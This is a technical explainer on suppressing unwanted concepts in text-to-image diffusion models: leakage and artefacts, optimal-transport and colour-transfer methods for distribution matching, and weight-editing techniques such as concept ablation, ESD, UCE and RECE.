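# Leakage and artefacts when distribution matching is used to suppress content in image generators

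## Image generators and what it means to suppress content

A text-to-image generator is a model that produces pictures from written descriptions, called prompts. People who build and use these models often want to keep certain things out of the pictures, such as nudity, a living painter's style, a copyrighted cartoon character, or an object that would spoil the scene. Suppression is any method that aims to do this, and the suppressed concept is the thing it aims to keep out.

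Using negation in a prompt to keep something out of an image often fails. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) asked Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used open model, for a plate of food with rice, beans, broccoli and meat, and ended the prompt with "And a pink elephant is missing". The picture contained a prominent pink elephant, which almost certainly would not have appeared if the prompt hadn't mentioned it.

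### How a diffusion model makes a picture

Stable Diffusion XL is a diffusion model, like most of the generators that researchers can study from the inside. Training takes a large collection of captioned pictures and adds random noise to them step by step, until only noise remains. In the notation of Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, a survey of suppression methods, each step replaces the picture xₜ₋₁ with a random draw from a normal distribution whose mean is √(1−βₜ)·xₜ₋₁ and whose variance is βₜ, a small number fixed in advance. So each step dims the picture slightly and adds a little noise. Any number of these steps combine into one:

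xₜ = aₜx₀ + bₜε

Here x₀ is the clean picture, ε is standard normal noise, and aₜ² + bₜ² = 1. The value of aₜ starts close to 1, when the picture is easy to see, and falls close to 0 by the last step. The network receives the noisy picture, the step number and the caption, and predicts ε. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average squared error of that prediction.

To generate a new picture, the model starts from pure noise, predicts the noise, removes part of it, and repeats. Ordinary versions take dozens of steps, while the faster version that Rodríguez and colleagues used takes four. The rough layout appears before the detail.

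A network that learns to predict noise also learns which pictures are likely. The score of a distribution is the gradient of the logarithm of its density, which points in the direction in which probability rises fastest. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe it as a guide for nudging a sample towards likelier regions. For a single clean picture x₀, the noisy versions form a bell curve around aₜx₀, and the gradient of its log-density at xₜ is −(xₜ − aₜx₀)/bₜ², which equals −ε/bₜ. Many clean pictures could lie behind the same xₜ, so the score of the whole distribution is the average of −ε/bₜ over all of them, weighted by how probable each one is given xₜ. A network that minimises squared error learns to output the average ε under the same weighting. Its prediction divided by −bₜ therefore estimates the score, and any method that alters the prediction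 alters which pictures the model makes likely.

Many newer generators use a variant called flow matching. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026) describes training as drawing a straight line from a noise sample to a picture and teaching the network to predict the velocity along that line. The generator then follows the predicted velocity from noise to picture in small steps. *Generative Predictive Control* (2025), a robotics paper, treats flow matching and diffusion as equivalent under some technical conditions. Most of what follows applies to both.

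Working on every pixel would be slow, so most systems first compress the picture with an autoencoder. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a pair of networks: an encoder that turns the picture into a much shorter list of numbers, called the latent, and a decoder that rebuilds the picture from it. These systems denoise the latent and run the decoder once at the end.

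The prompt enters through a text encoder, usually one that stays frozen while the rest of the model trains. It turns each token of the prompt (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. Inside the denoising network, cross-attention layers connect these vectors to the image. Such a layer computes a query from each patch of the image, and a key and a value from each token. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the output is

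softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

The product QKᵀ gives a score for how well each patch matches each token. The softmax turns each patch's scores into weights that add up to 1, and the patch receives the weighted sum of the tokens' values. Self-attention uses the same formula but takes the queries, keys and values all from the image, so distant parts of a picture can match in lighting, texture or subject.

This arrangement may explain why an elephant can appear in the picture when the prompt says there isn't one. The token "elephant" supplies a key and a value whatever the rest of the sentence says about it. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in three open models. They took prompts that mention a thing without calling for it, rewrote each one to ask for it, and generated both versions from the same starting noise. Each token naming the thing received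 2.8% to 4.4% of the attention under the original prompts and 3.0% to 5.0% under the rewritten ones. Words such as "no" received less than ordinary words did. The unwanted thing also appeared more often when its name received a larger share of the attention. This is only a correlation, and the prompts included figures of speech and hidden objects as well as negations, so it doesn't establish the cause.

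Classifier-free guidance also strengthens the prompt's influence. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The sampler amplifies the difference between the two predictions by starting at the empty-prompt prediction and moving past the prompted one. A setting called the guidance scale determines how far it moves.

### Suppression as distribution matching

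Running one prompt a thousand times with different starting noise produces a thousand different images, some kinds common and others rare. A distribution over images describes this pattern by assigning a probability to every possible image. Activations, the numbers the network computes while it generates an image, also have distributions. A histogram of one activation's values over a few hundred prompts approximates that activation's distribution.

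Training an image generator already involves matching distributions. Lai and colleagues describe it as adjusting the model until the distribution of its outputs is as close as possible to that of the training pictures, according to some measure of discrepancy. Nobody can write down the distribution of the training pictures, so the measure has to use samples.

Suppression matches a different pair of distributions. The source distribution is the images or activations the model produces for prompts with the concept, and the target distribution is those it produces for prompts without it. Because there is no single correct picture of a street without cars, a method can only require that the results for "a street with a car" become as varied, as plausible and as free of cars as the results for "a street". Rodríguez and colleagues formalise this for activations. Given a source distribution μ and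 a target distribution ν, they look for a transport map, a function T that moves values drawn from μ so that the results approximately follow ν.

The match is only approximate, so it can leave some probability on pictures that contain the concept. A method that suppresses elephants ninety-nine times in a hundred still produces an elephant once. The match also depends on the prompts used to generate the samples, so it may not hold for other prompts that people write.

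Suppression can act in three places:

- Methods that act on the weights, the numbers that training has set, change the model itself through further training or a direct formula; this is concept erasure.
- Methods that act on activations leave the weights alone and correct the network's internal numbers while the picture forms, as Rodríguez and colleagues did with the pink elephant.
- Methods that act on sampling change the route from noise to picture, for instance by guiding each step away from a negative prompt, a separate text that names what to avoid.

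The literature uses the term "concept erasure" more loosely. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, applies it to a method that only changes activations. The narrow sense is more useful because an edit to the weights is present in every copy of the model, while a correction to activations or sampling works only as long as whoever runs the model leaves it switched on. Where to intervene can also depend on the generator. *SHIFT* (2026) steers activations in FLUX.1, a newer transformer-based model, partly because one version of FLUX.1 runs at a fixed guidance scale, which makes methods based on further training hard to apply.

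### How suppression fails

The plainest failure is leakage, where an ordinary prompt still produces the suppressed concept. Residual leakage is the rate at which the concept still appears in the outputs, and it depends on both the prompts and the detector used. Wu and colleagues ran several methods on prompts that tend to produce nudity and counted the exposed body parts that a detector found. The count was 612 for the unmodified model, 83 with a weight-editing method called RECE, 24 with an activation method called CASteer, and 13 with their own activation method, RASteer. But the detector also counts bellies, armpits and feet, which made up more than half of the original 612, so the total is a weaker measure of nudity than it seems.

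Negation gives a picture of leakage where no suppression method is at work at all, and the published rates differ widely:

| Study | What the prompts negate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | whole objects, from templates | object drawn in at most 12% of images by proprietary generators, 34% to 64% by open ones |
| Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* | objects, attributes, relations and combinations | human raters saw the negated concept in 87.3% of images from two open models |
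| Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench* | attributes and relations of objects that must stay | for colour, accuracy fell from 85.0% on a positive request to 31.3% on a negated one |

Much of the spread probably comes from the prompts. A template such as a bathroom with "no horse anywhere" excludes something that would rarely appear there, whereas "a non-red cup" requires the model to draw the cup and avoid only the colour. The low figures for proprietary systems still need some caution, because those systems rewrite the user's prompt before generating an image. When Huang and colleagues gave one company's rewrites to open models, the rate on the same templates fell to 11% or below, mainly because the rewriter had deleted the unwanted word. On negations from real users' prompts, the rate over all eight generators was 60%. Little of this is due to chance, since when the name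 of the unwanted thing was blanked out of the test prompts, the thing appeared in at most 9% of images for any generator and kind of prompt.

Suppression can also fail later, when a concept that stayed absent under the developers' test prompts reappears after someone changes the wording or the model. Hobbyists and businesses routinely fine-tune models, that is, train them further on a few pictures of their own. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning after concept erasure can weaken or even reverse the erasure. By their account, this can happen even when users are not trying to bring the concept back. A model can therefore have low residual leakage on the day of release but high residual capacity, meaning the remaining ability to produce the concept, whether or not ordinary prompts bring it out.

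Suppression can also damage images it should not affect. An artefact is a visible defect caused by the suppression rather than the prompt. When Wu and colleagues used an existing activation method to suppress Sonic, the video-game hedgehog, a prompt for Snoopy produced an ordinary dog. The method detects and reduces activations that point in Sonic's direction, but Snoopy's activations partly point the same way. At the default threshold, the method acted on 65% of Snoopy's activations and missed 21% of Sonic's. A stricter threshold would spare more of Snoopy's activations but miss more of Sonic's, reducing artefacts but increasing leakage.

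The same tension affects how to read a good score for image quality. Wu and colleagues compared pictures of everyday scenes before and after the suppression of nudity, using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures the difference between the statistics of two sets of images. A method called SPM scored 2.57, by far the smallest change of any method they tried, but it also left 608 of the 612 body parts in place.

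### The word "leakage"

Leakage has a different meaning in style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another. In diffusion-based style transfer, content leakage means that objects from the style picture enter the output. *Only-Style* (Aravanis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a vintage-poster picture of a car supplies the style for several other pictures, and parts of the car appear in them. The paper's detector marks a patch of the new picture as leakage when the patch's features resemble the style picture's subject more than the prompted subject by a set margin. It can do this halfway through denoising, because a picture's subject takes shape early.

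In an older paper, *ArtFlow*, An, Huang and colleagues (2021) use nearly the same phrase, "content leak", to mean the loss of detail from the content picture, the one that is to receive the new style. They tested three style-transfer methods by feeding each method's output back in as the new content picture twenty times, and by the end could hardly recognise any of the original detail. Part of the cause was a decoder that could not rebuild a picture exactly, so small errors built up with each round.

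In suppression, leakage means that content the method should have removed is still there. ArtFlow uses the term in nearly the opposite sense. A method with no content leak in that sense preserves everything in the content picture, including anything a suppression method would have to remove.

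## How one distribution is mapped onto another

When each value is a single number, such as a pixel's brightness or one activation inside a network, a short formula gives the exact transport map from the source distribution to the target. There is usually no such formula for values made up of several numbers, so image-processing researchers have developed a series of approximations, mostly to give one picture the colours of another.

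### Matching by rank

The one-dimensional formula follows from a change of variables, with which Pitié, Kokaram and Dahyot (2007), in *Automated colour grading using colour distribution transfer*, begin their account of colour transfer. Let f and g be the densities of the source and the target. If a map t sends u to v, the probability in a small interval around u has to equal the probability in the interval where it lands, so f(u)du = g(v)dv. Adding up both sides from the left gives F(u) = G(t(u)), where F and G are the cumulative distributions: F(u) is the share of source values at or below u, and G(v) is the share of target values at or below v. The map is therefore

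t(u) = G⁻¹(F(u))

F turns a source value into its rank, and G⁻¹ turns that rank into the target value with the same rank. For example, a pixel brighter than 70% of the source picture receives the brightness that exceeds 70% of the target picture. For a greyscale picture with 256 levels, the whole map fits in a look-up table of 256 entries.

In image processing, this operation is called histogram matching, or histogram specification. When the target makes every grey level equally common, it is called histogram equalisation, the usual way to increase the contrast of a dull picture. *Transportation Distances on the Circle and Applications* (2009) treats both as special cases of optimal transport, the problem of turning one distribution into another at the lowest total cost.

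The cost of moving x to y is usually the squared distance between them. Matching values by rank minimises the total cost. For two source values a < b and two target values c < d, sending a to c and b to d has a total cost of (a−c)² + (b−d)². Crossing the pairs adds 2(b−a)(d−c). Uncrossing any crossed pair therefore lowers the total, and only the order-preserving map has no crossed pairs. *A survey of Optimal Transport for Computer Graphics and Computer Vision* (Bonneel and Digne, 2023) gives the same sorting rule for any cost that is a convex function of distance. Concave costs, under which one long move can have a lower cost than two short ones, need more complicated algorithms.

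Cozzi and Santambrogio (2024), in *Long-Time Asymptotics of the Sliced-Wasserstein Flow*, state the theorem behind the formula for a source without atoms, meaning that no single value has positive probability. Under this condition, exactly one non-decreasing map turns the source into the target, and that map is optimal. A map has to send all of an atom to the same place, so if the source is one point and the target is two points with half the probability each, no map exists. Thousands of pixels in a real picture share each grey level, so histogram matching usually reaches its target only approximately.

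Ranking values also requires a lowest value, and hue has none because it runs in a circle from red through green and blue back to red. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes solving this by cutting the circle at a suitable point and matching ranks along the resulting line.

### A worked example

Let the source be {2, 4, 6, 8} and the target {1, 1.5, 2, 2.5}. Each set could be the brightnesses of four pixels, or one activation recorded on four prompts. The table compares rank matching with two other ways of transforming the source values.

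| Source value | Rank matching | Shift by the difference in means | Ranks reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1.25 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 4.75 | 1 |
| Average squared move | 13.375 | 10.5625 | 18.375 |

The four pairs from rank matching lie on a straight line, t(u) = 0.25u + 0.5. The source has mean 5 and the target has mean 1.75, so the mean shift subtracts 3.25 from every value. This gives the right mean but keeps the source's spread, and all four results fall outside the target's range of 1 to 2.5. The shift has the lowest transport cost of the three maps only because it doesn't reach the target. Reversing the ranks reaches the target with the same four values as rank matching, but it turns the darkest pixel into the brightest and has a higher transport cost.

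The pairs do not specify how to map values that were not in the sample. The formula sends 5 to 1.5, because half the source values are at or below 5 and 1.5 is the lowest target value with half the target values at or below it. The straight line sends 5 to 1.75. The formula sends 10 to 2.5, the top of the target range, while the line sends it to 3. Anyone who estimates a map from one set of values and applies it to another has to choose between such rules.

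### Optimal transport in several dimensions

Three numbers make up a colour, and colours have no natural order from lowest to highest. Optimal transport still applies, because it only needs a cost. Gaspard Monge posed the problem in 1781 as moving a pile of earth with the least effort. In its modern form, one looks among all the maps T that turn f into g for the one with the smallest value of

∫ ‖T(x) − x‖² f(x) dx

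This is the optimal transport map. The square root of the smallest value is the Wasserstein distance W₂ between the two distributions. For the four numbers above, W₂ is √13.375, or about 3.66.

According to Brenier's theorem, which Cozzi and Santambrogio state for distributions with densities, a map is optimal exactly when it is the gradient of a convex function. On a line, such a gradient is a function that never decreases, so rank matching is the one-dimensional case. Pitié and Kokaram conclude in *The Linear Monge-Kantorovitch Linear Colour Mapping for Example-Based Colour Transfer* that the brightest areas of a picture therefore stay the brightest.

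The map is harder to compute than to define. For two samples with the same number of equally weighted points, Ferradans, Papadakis and colleagues (2013), in *Regularized Discrete Optimal Transport*, write the map as a one-to-one pairing that minimises the total cost. Four points allow 24 pairings, and the number grows as the factorial of the sample size. Leonid Kantorovich's 1942 reformulation avoids trying them all. It lets the probability at one point split between several destinations, which also deals with atoms, and turns the search into a linear program. A photograph has millions of pixels, but Bonneel and Digne report that memory can become a bottleneck for the fastest general solver at around 40,000 points, and such problems typically take minutes.

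### Approximations for colour

Colour transfer treats a picture as a cloud of points, one per pixel, with the red, green and blue values as coordinates. It changes the source picture's cloud to resemble the target picture's. The cloud omits pixel positions, so a picture and a scrambled copy of it have the same distribution, and even a perfect match does not constrain where the colours appear. A perfect match does fix how many pixels have each colour, which is a problem when one picture contains more sky than the other.

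The simplest method matches only the mean and variance of each channel. Pitié and colleagues credit the first popular version to Reinhard and colleagues, and it usually goes by the name of Reinhard's transfer. With μ for the mean and σ for the standard deviation of a channel, and the subscripts u and v for source and target, the map is

t(u) = (σᵤ⁻¹σᵥ)(u − μᵤ) + μᵥ

For the worked example, the standard deviations are 2.236 and 0.559, their ratio is 0.25, and the map is again 0.25u + 0.5. It agrees with rank matching only because the two sets of numbers have the same shape. If the target were {1.19, 1.19, 2.31, 2.31}, which has nearly the same mean and variance, Reinhard's transfer would still produce about 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5, and the values 1.5 and 2 would lie in the gap between the target's clusters. So the method does not match the shape of each channel's histogram or the way the channels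 vary together.

In most pictures red, green and blue rise and fall together, so Reinhard and colleagues worked in the lαβ colour space, whose channels are much less correlated. Pitié and Kokaram find that this helps somewhat but cannot remove the correlation in every picture. *Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Characteristic Flows for Optimal Transport* (2025) still uses Reinhard and colleagues' method as a baseline, along with histogram matching in each channel, to test a neural method for colour transfer.

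Matching the covariance as well brings in the relation between channels. The covariance matrix Σ holds the variance of each channel and the covariance of each pair. Pitié and Kokaram look for a linear map

t(u) = T(u − μᵤ) + μᵥ, with TΣᵤTᵀ = Σᵥ

and show that many matrices T satisfy the condition. If A and B are any matrices with AAᵀ = Σᵤ and BBᵀ = Σᵥ, every solution has the form T = BQA⁻¹, where Q is a rotation or a reflection. The four-number example has a small version of this freedom. Its variances are 5 and 0.3125, so T² = 0.0625 and T can be 0.25 or −0.25. The negative solution is the one that reverses the ranks.

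In three dimensions Q can vary continuously, and the choice matters. One common way to compute A and B, the Cholesky decomposition, gives different colours when the channels come in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue. Pitié and Kokaram settle the choice by minimising the displacement cost, which leaves a single answer:

T = Σᵤ^(−½) (Σᵤ^½ Σᵥ Σᵤ^½)^½ Σᵤ^(−½)

For two normal distributions, this map is the optimal transport map and matches them completely. For other distributions, it matches only what the mean and covariance determine, so features such as skewed histograms, separate clusters of colour, and curved relations between channels remain unmatched.

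Histogram matching in each channel separately goes further in one respect, because it reproduces all three marginals in full, but it does not account for how the channels combine. For example, suppose a source picture has two pixels with two channels each, (0, 0) and (1, 1), and a target picture has pixels (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each channel contains one 0 and one 1 in both pictures, so the histograms already agree and the method changes nothing, although the pictures have no pixel in common. The covariance between the channels is +0.25 in the source and −0.25 in the target, and a linear map that flips the second channel would correct it. Matching separate histograms is therefore not a straightforward improvement on matching covariance, because it misses every dependence between channels.

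### Iterative distribution transfer

The two-pixel example suggests a way to match the whole distribution while still working in one dimension at a time. The matching uses the sum and difference of the two channels instead of the channels themselves, which is equivalent to turning the axes by 45 degrees. The source pixels have sums 0 and 2, and both have difference 0. The target pixels both have sum 1, and their differences (first channel minus second) are −1 and 1. Rank matching along the new axes sets both sums to 1 and the differences to −1 and 1. Converted back into channels, these are (0, 1) and (1, 0), the target picture. Because the source pixels have the same difference, the program has to rank them arbitrarily on that axis, but either order gives the right pair.

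Pitié, Kokaram and Dahyot (2005), in *N-dimensional probability density function transfer and its application to colour transfer*, turned this idea into a general algorithm, iterative distribution transfer. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a set of perpendicular axes e₁, …, e_N, for instance at random.
2. Project the source and target points onto each axis.
3. For each axis i, find the rank-matching map tᵢ between the two projections.
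4. Move each source point along every axis by tᵢ(eᵢᵀu) − eᵢᵀu, the amount its projection has to move.

The next round starts from the moved points with new axes, and the process stops when the projections agree on every axis. The two distributions then match fully, because the projections onto all possible axes determine a distribution. The original three channels are only three of those axes. The work in each round grows in proportion to the number of pixels. In the 2007 version, Pitié and colleagues add a separate clean-up stage to reduce grain.

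A single round already achieves part of what the simpler methods do. Thurin, Boyer and Nadjahi (2026) note in *Convergence Rates for Distribution Matching with Sliced Optimal Transport* that after one round the points have the same mean and average squared length as the target. Together these determine the total variance, but not how it is divided between directions.

Pitié and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when the target is a standard normal distribution, which has the same bell-shaped spread in every direction. Their proof uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are equal. For a standard normal target g, and any perpendicular axes, it splits into two parts:

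D(f‖g) = D(f‖f₁f₂⋯f_N) + Σᵢ D(fᵢ‖gᵢ)

The left part measures how strongly the source's coordinates depend on one another, and the sum measures how far its marginals fᵢ are from the target's marginals gᵢ. One round matches every marginal on the chosen axes, so the sum drops to zero. The left part stays the same because each coordinate is moved by its own invertible function. Each round therefore lowers the divergence by the value the sum had before that round. The divergence cannot fall below zero, so these values must shrink towards zero over successive rounds, and because the axes are random, this forces the marginals to agree in every direction.

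The split works because a standard normal distribution is the product of its marginals along any set of perpendicular axes. Most colour distributions lack this property, so Pitié and colleagues propose mapping the source to a standard normal with t_f, mapping the target to the same normal with t_g, and inverting the second map, which gives t_g⁻¹(t_f(u)). The proof covers this method for any pair of continuous distributions. In practice they run the algorithm directly from source to target, which is supported by experiments but not by the proof.

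For that case they ran 100 simulations in two dimensions and 100 in three, with random sources and targets, and the average divergence fell steadily over about a dozen rounds. They conclude that the algorithm converges for any continuous distribution, but simulations can't establish that. They also had to estimate the divergence from heavily smoothed samples, which made it look smaller than it was. Choosing axes far from those of earlier rounds, rather than at random, cut the number of rounds by 53% in two dimensions and 33% in three.

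### The sliced Wasserstein distance

Projections also give a distance that is much cheaper to compute than W₂. Project both distributions onto a direction θ, find the Wasserstein distance between the projections by sorting, and average its square over all directions:

SW₂² = average over θ of W₂²(source along θ, target along θ)

This is the squared sliced Wasserstein distance. Programs estimate it from randomly chosen directions. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) traces the approach to a 2011 computer-graphics paper by Rabin, Peyré, Delon and Bernot, which appeared some years after the iterative transfer.

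The sliced distance is zero only when the distributions are equal, but it can be much smaller than the ordinary one. In the two-pixel example, each pixel has to move a distance of 1, so W₂² is 1. The squared distance is 0 along either original channel, 0.5 along the 45-degree axes, and about 0.18 on average over all directions. A mismatch that shows up only in certain directions therefore counts for less, and a program that samples few directions may miss it.

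Later authors described each round of the iterative transfer as a step of stochastic gradient descent on the squared sliced distance. Thurin and colleagues study a version that moves each point only a fraction γ of the way in each round, so γ = 1 gives the original algorithm. They prove that this version converges when both distributions are normal with mean zero. When the target is a standard normal and γ in round k is 1/(k+1)^α, with α between 2/3 and 1, they show that the expected squared distance is at most a constant divided by k^(2α−1). These results all require γ to shrink over time, so they don't cover the original algorithm, where γ stays at 1.

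In experiments with mixtures of normal distributions, each represented by 500 samples, the distance between the distributions fell at every dimension tested, from 5 to 100, but it fell more slowly in higher dimensions. Steps that shrank very gradually worked better than full steps. Slow convergence is less of a concern for colour, which has only three dimensions, than for long lists of activations.

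*λ-geodesic convexity of the squared sliced-Wasserstein distance* (2026) recounts that Marc Bernot replaced the random axes with all directions at once. When the steps also become very small, the points follow a smooth path called the sliced Wasserstein flow. This flow always moves downhill on the squared sliced distance, but that distance is not convex, so the descent could stop before reaching the target. *Geometry and analytic properties of the sliced Wasserstein space* (2023) listed convergence as an open question for this reason. Cozzi and Santambrogio then proved that the flow reaches a standard normal target from any starting distribution with finite entropy and variance, and that the squared distance at time t is at most a constant divided by t.

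Cozzi and Santambrogio also give a case where the source never reaches the target. The source has half its probability at (−1, 0) and half at (1, 0), and the target has half at (0, π/2) and half at (0, −π/2). The pulls from the different directions cancel exactly, so no point moves. The example depends on atoms, which are single points with positive probability. Cozzi and Santambrogio suspect, but have not proved, that a source with finite entropy would always converge. The original algorithm uses random axes, which would upset this particular balance.

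Cozzi and Santambrogio prove that even when the flow reaches the target distribution exactly, the map it produces is not, in general, the optimal transport map. Two methods can therefore match the full distribution and still send the same source colour to different target colours, much as rank matching and reversed ranks did with the four numbers. According to Nguyen, how to obtain a meaningful transport map from one-dimensional projections is still an open question.

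## Training a model to output a replacement for the concept

Concept erasure can match two distributions without a transport map. It changes the model's weights, rather than moving finished pictures, until prompts for the suppressed concept produce the pictures that another prompt already produces. This method is called concept ablation. Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023), in *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, used it on Grumpy Cat, a real cat famous online for its frown. After training, prompts for Grumpy Cat produced ordinary cats. The source distribution is the model's output for prompts such as "photo of a Grumpy Cat", the target distribution is its output for "photo of a cat", and "cat" is the anchor.

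Kumari and colleagues first tried maximising the model's training loss on pictures of the suppressed concept, such as Grumpy Cat. This made the model worse at drawing the concept, but the objective did not specify what to draw instead. With longer training, the pictures turned into noise and related concepts deteriorated too. Training the model to output a replacement, called an anchor, gives the training an end point.

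### From a divergence to a squared difference

Concept ablation starts from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q, KL(p‖q) is the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. Here p is the original model with an anchor prompt a, and q is the model in training with the matching prompt s for the suppressed concept. Each sample is a whole denoising path, from pure noise x_T to the clean picture x₀. The derivation has five steps:

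1. Each denoising step depends only on the current noisy picture and the prompt, so the probability of a path is a product: the probability of the starting noise times the probability of every step after it.
2. The logarithm turns the ratio of two products into a sum. Both models start from the same noise distribution, so that term cancels.
3. Averaging the rest over the anchor's paths leaves one KL divergence per step, between p(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, a) and q(xₜ₋₁|xₜ, s).
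4. Both of these are normal distributions with the same fixed variance σₜ². The KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means, divided by 2σₜ².
5. Each mean is a fixed combination of xₜ and the predicted noise. Both models have the same xₜ, so the means differ only through the predictions.

With all the constants gathered into a weight wₜ, the loss is the average of

wₜ‖ε_old(xₜ, a) − ε_new(xₜ, s)‖²

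where ε_old and ε_new are the noise predictions of the original network and the one in training. Matching two distributions over pictures has become a comparison of two predictions for the same noisy picture.

Kumari and colleagues had ChatGPT write 200 prompts containing the word "cat", generated 1,000 pictures from them, and added noise to the pictures. They then replaced "cat" with "Grumpy Cat" in each prompt. To save memory, they took the anchor's prediction from the network being trained rather than from a stored copy of the original. This works only if the network's response to "cat" doesn't change, which is doubtful when "Grumpy Cat" contains the same word. They therefore added the ordinary training loss on the cat pictures to keep that response stable. The procedure takes about five minutes per concept.

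Another variant labels the cat pictures "Grumpy Cat" and trains the network to predict the noise in the usual way. If the original network is accurate, its prediction is the average of the noise, so both versions have the same optimum. Individual noise samples scatter around that average, which probably explains why the variant learned more slowly.

The anchor can be a paraphrase of the original prompt instead of a broader category. Kumari and colleagues used this approach for prompts that make a model reproduce a training image almost exactly, choosing paraphrases that rarely produced the copy. Across eight such images, the average rate of near-copies fell from 60.1% to 0.3%.

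### ESD, UCE and RECE

Other weight edits keep the idea of matching an output but change what has to match. ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which Gandikota and colleagues published in 2023, trains the network's prediction for the suppressed concept towards

ε_old(xₜ, ∅) − η[ε_old(xₜ, s) − ε_old(xₜ, ∅)]

where ∅ is the empty prompt and η sets the strength. The difference in square brackets is the one that classifier-free guidance amplifies, so ESD builds guidance away from the concept into the weights. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AdvAnchor*, treat this combination of predictions as an anchor. Wen, Zeng and Ding (2026), in *AutoAnchor*, class ESD as anchor-free, since it names no replacement concept.

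The formula still implies a target distribution. Dividing the predictions by −bₜ turns them into scores, and the combined score is the gradient of the logarithm of p(x)·[p(x)/p(x|s)]^η. By Bayes' rule, p(x|s)/p(x) is proportional to p(s|x), the probability that picture x shows the concept. The target density is therefore proportional to

p(x)/p(s|x)^η

With η = 1, a picture with a 0.8 probability of showing the concept gets one eightieth the weight of an equally common picture with a 0.01 probability of showing it. The calculation applies to each noise level separately, so it describes finished pictures only approximately. Because p(x) covers everything the model draws without a prompt, the replacement for a car may be unrelated to cars.

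UCE (Unified Concept Editing) matches numbers from an earlier stage than the predicted noise. As Xie and colleagues set out, a cross-attention layer obtains the keys and values by multiplying the text embeddings by matrices. UCE replaces such a matrix W with a new matrix W′. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models*, write its objective as a least-squares problem. If the columns of S, A and R are the embeddings of the suppressed concepts, their anchors and the concepts to keep, UCE minimises

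‖W′S − WA‖² + ‖W′R − WR‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives W′ = W(ASᵀ + RRᵀ)(SSᵀ + RRᵀ)⁻¹, provided the inverse exists. A computer can compute W′ directly from this formula, without any training images.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose W leaves every embedding unchanged, the suppressed concept is (1, 0), its anchor is (0, 1), and a concept to keep is (0.6, 0.8). Replacing W with the matrix whose columns are (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.25) maps the suppressed concept exactly to its anchor and leaves the kept concept unchanged. But it also moves a neighbouring, unlisted concept from (0.8, 0.6) to (0.45, 0.95). UCE protects only the concepts on its list, and how it changes other concepts depends on their embeddings.

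In the example, the edited matrix maps the embedding (−0.33, 1.33) to (1, 0), the output that the suppressed concept gave before the edit. RECE (Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure; Gong et al., 2024) tries to close this gap by solving for such an embedding, editing the matrix again to send it to the anchor, and repeating. In a real network, one embedding has to reproduce the old output of many matrices at once, so RECE looks for the closest fit. Each round also adds a condition that may conflict with the concepts to keep.

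Sun and colleagues restrict the edit to a rotation or reflection of the matrix's output. This preserves lengths and angles, so the edit can't distort the geometry of unlisted concepts. But it rules out an exact solution in the example, because the suppressed concept and its anchor lie at different angles from the concept to keep. A small test on one concept, a cat, motivated the restriction. Halving the weights hardly changed the pictures, applying the same slight rotation to all the columns changed the cat into something else, and rotating each column separately ruined the image quality.

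### How much leakage the loss tolerates

KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first. Suppose that prompts for Grumpy Cat now give ordinary cats 95% of the time, in the same proportions as the anchor does, and Grumpy Cat the other 5%. Suppose also that the anchor never gives Grumpy Cat. For every ordinary cat, the anchor's density is 1/0.95 times the model's, so

KL(anchor‖model) = ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.051 nats

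KL(model‖anchor) is infinite because the model gives positive probability to pictures that the anchor never produces. In the other direction, KL(anchor‖model) would be only 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) even if the model leaked half the time.

Concept ablation minimises KL(anchor‖model), the tolerant direction. Novello, Fontana and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Diffusion Model Unlearning with f-Divergence* that the optimum is a perfect match whichever divergence is used. The direction therefore matters only when training stops early or the network can't reach a perfect match. Both are likely in practice, as Kumari and colleagues typically trained for 100 steps. The infinite value is also an idealisation, since normal distributions give every noisy picture some density.

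The direction of the KL divergence makes no difference at a single denoising step, because the squared distance between two means is the same both ways. It does change which noisy pictures the loss is averaged over. KL(anchor‖model) uses pictures of ordinary cats, so a model could predict badly on a half-finished Grumpy Cat with little effect on the loss.

Kumari and colleagues tested what they call an approximation to reverse KL, which averages over pictures of the suppressed concept. The exact version would need pictures generated by the model being trained. For characters such as Grumpy Cat and R2D2, the approximation suppressed the concept about as well as ordinary concept ablation but did more damage to related concepts. For styles, it worked slightly better. After ordinary ablation of Van Gogh, the prompt "starry night painting" still produced the famous picture, but the reverse version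 removed it. This fits the argument about tolerance, though the evidence is a few sample pictures.

### Other divergences

Novello and colleagues replace KL with any f-divergence, a family of the form

D_f(p‖q) = ∫ q(x) f(p(x)/q(x)) dx

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives KL. For normal distributions with equal variance, every member of the family grows with the distance between the means, and some have a simple formula. If m is the squared difference between the two noise predictions, the squared Hellinger distance gives the loss −exp(−m), and the χ² divergence gives exp(m), apart from a weight for the time step.

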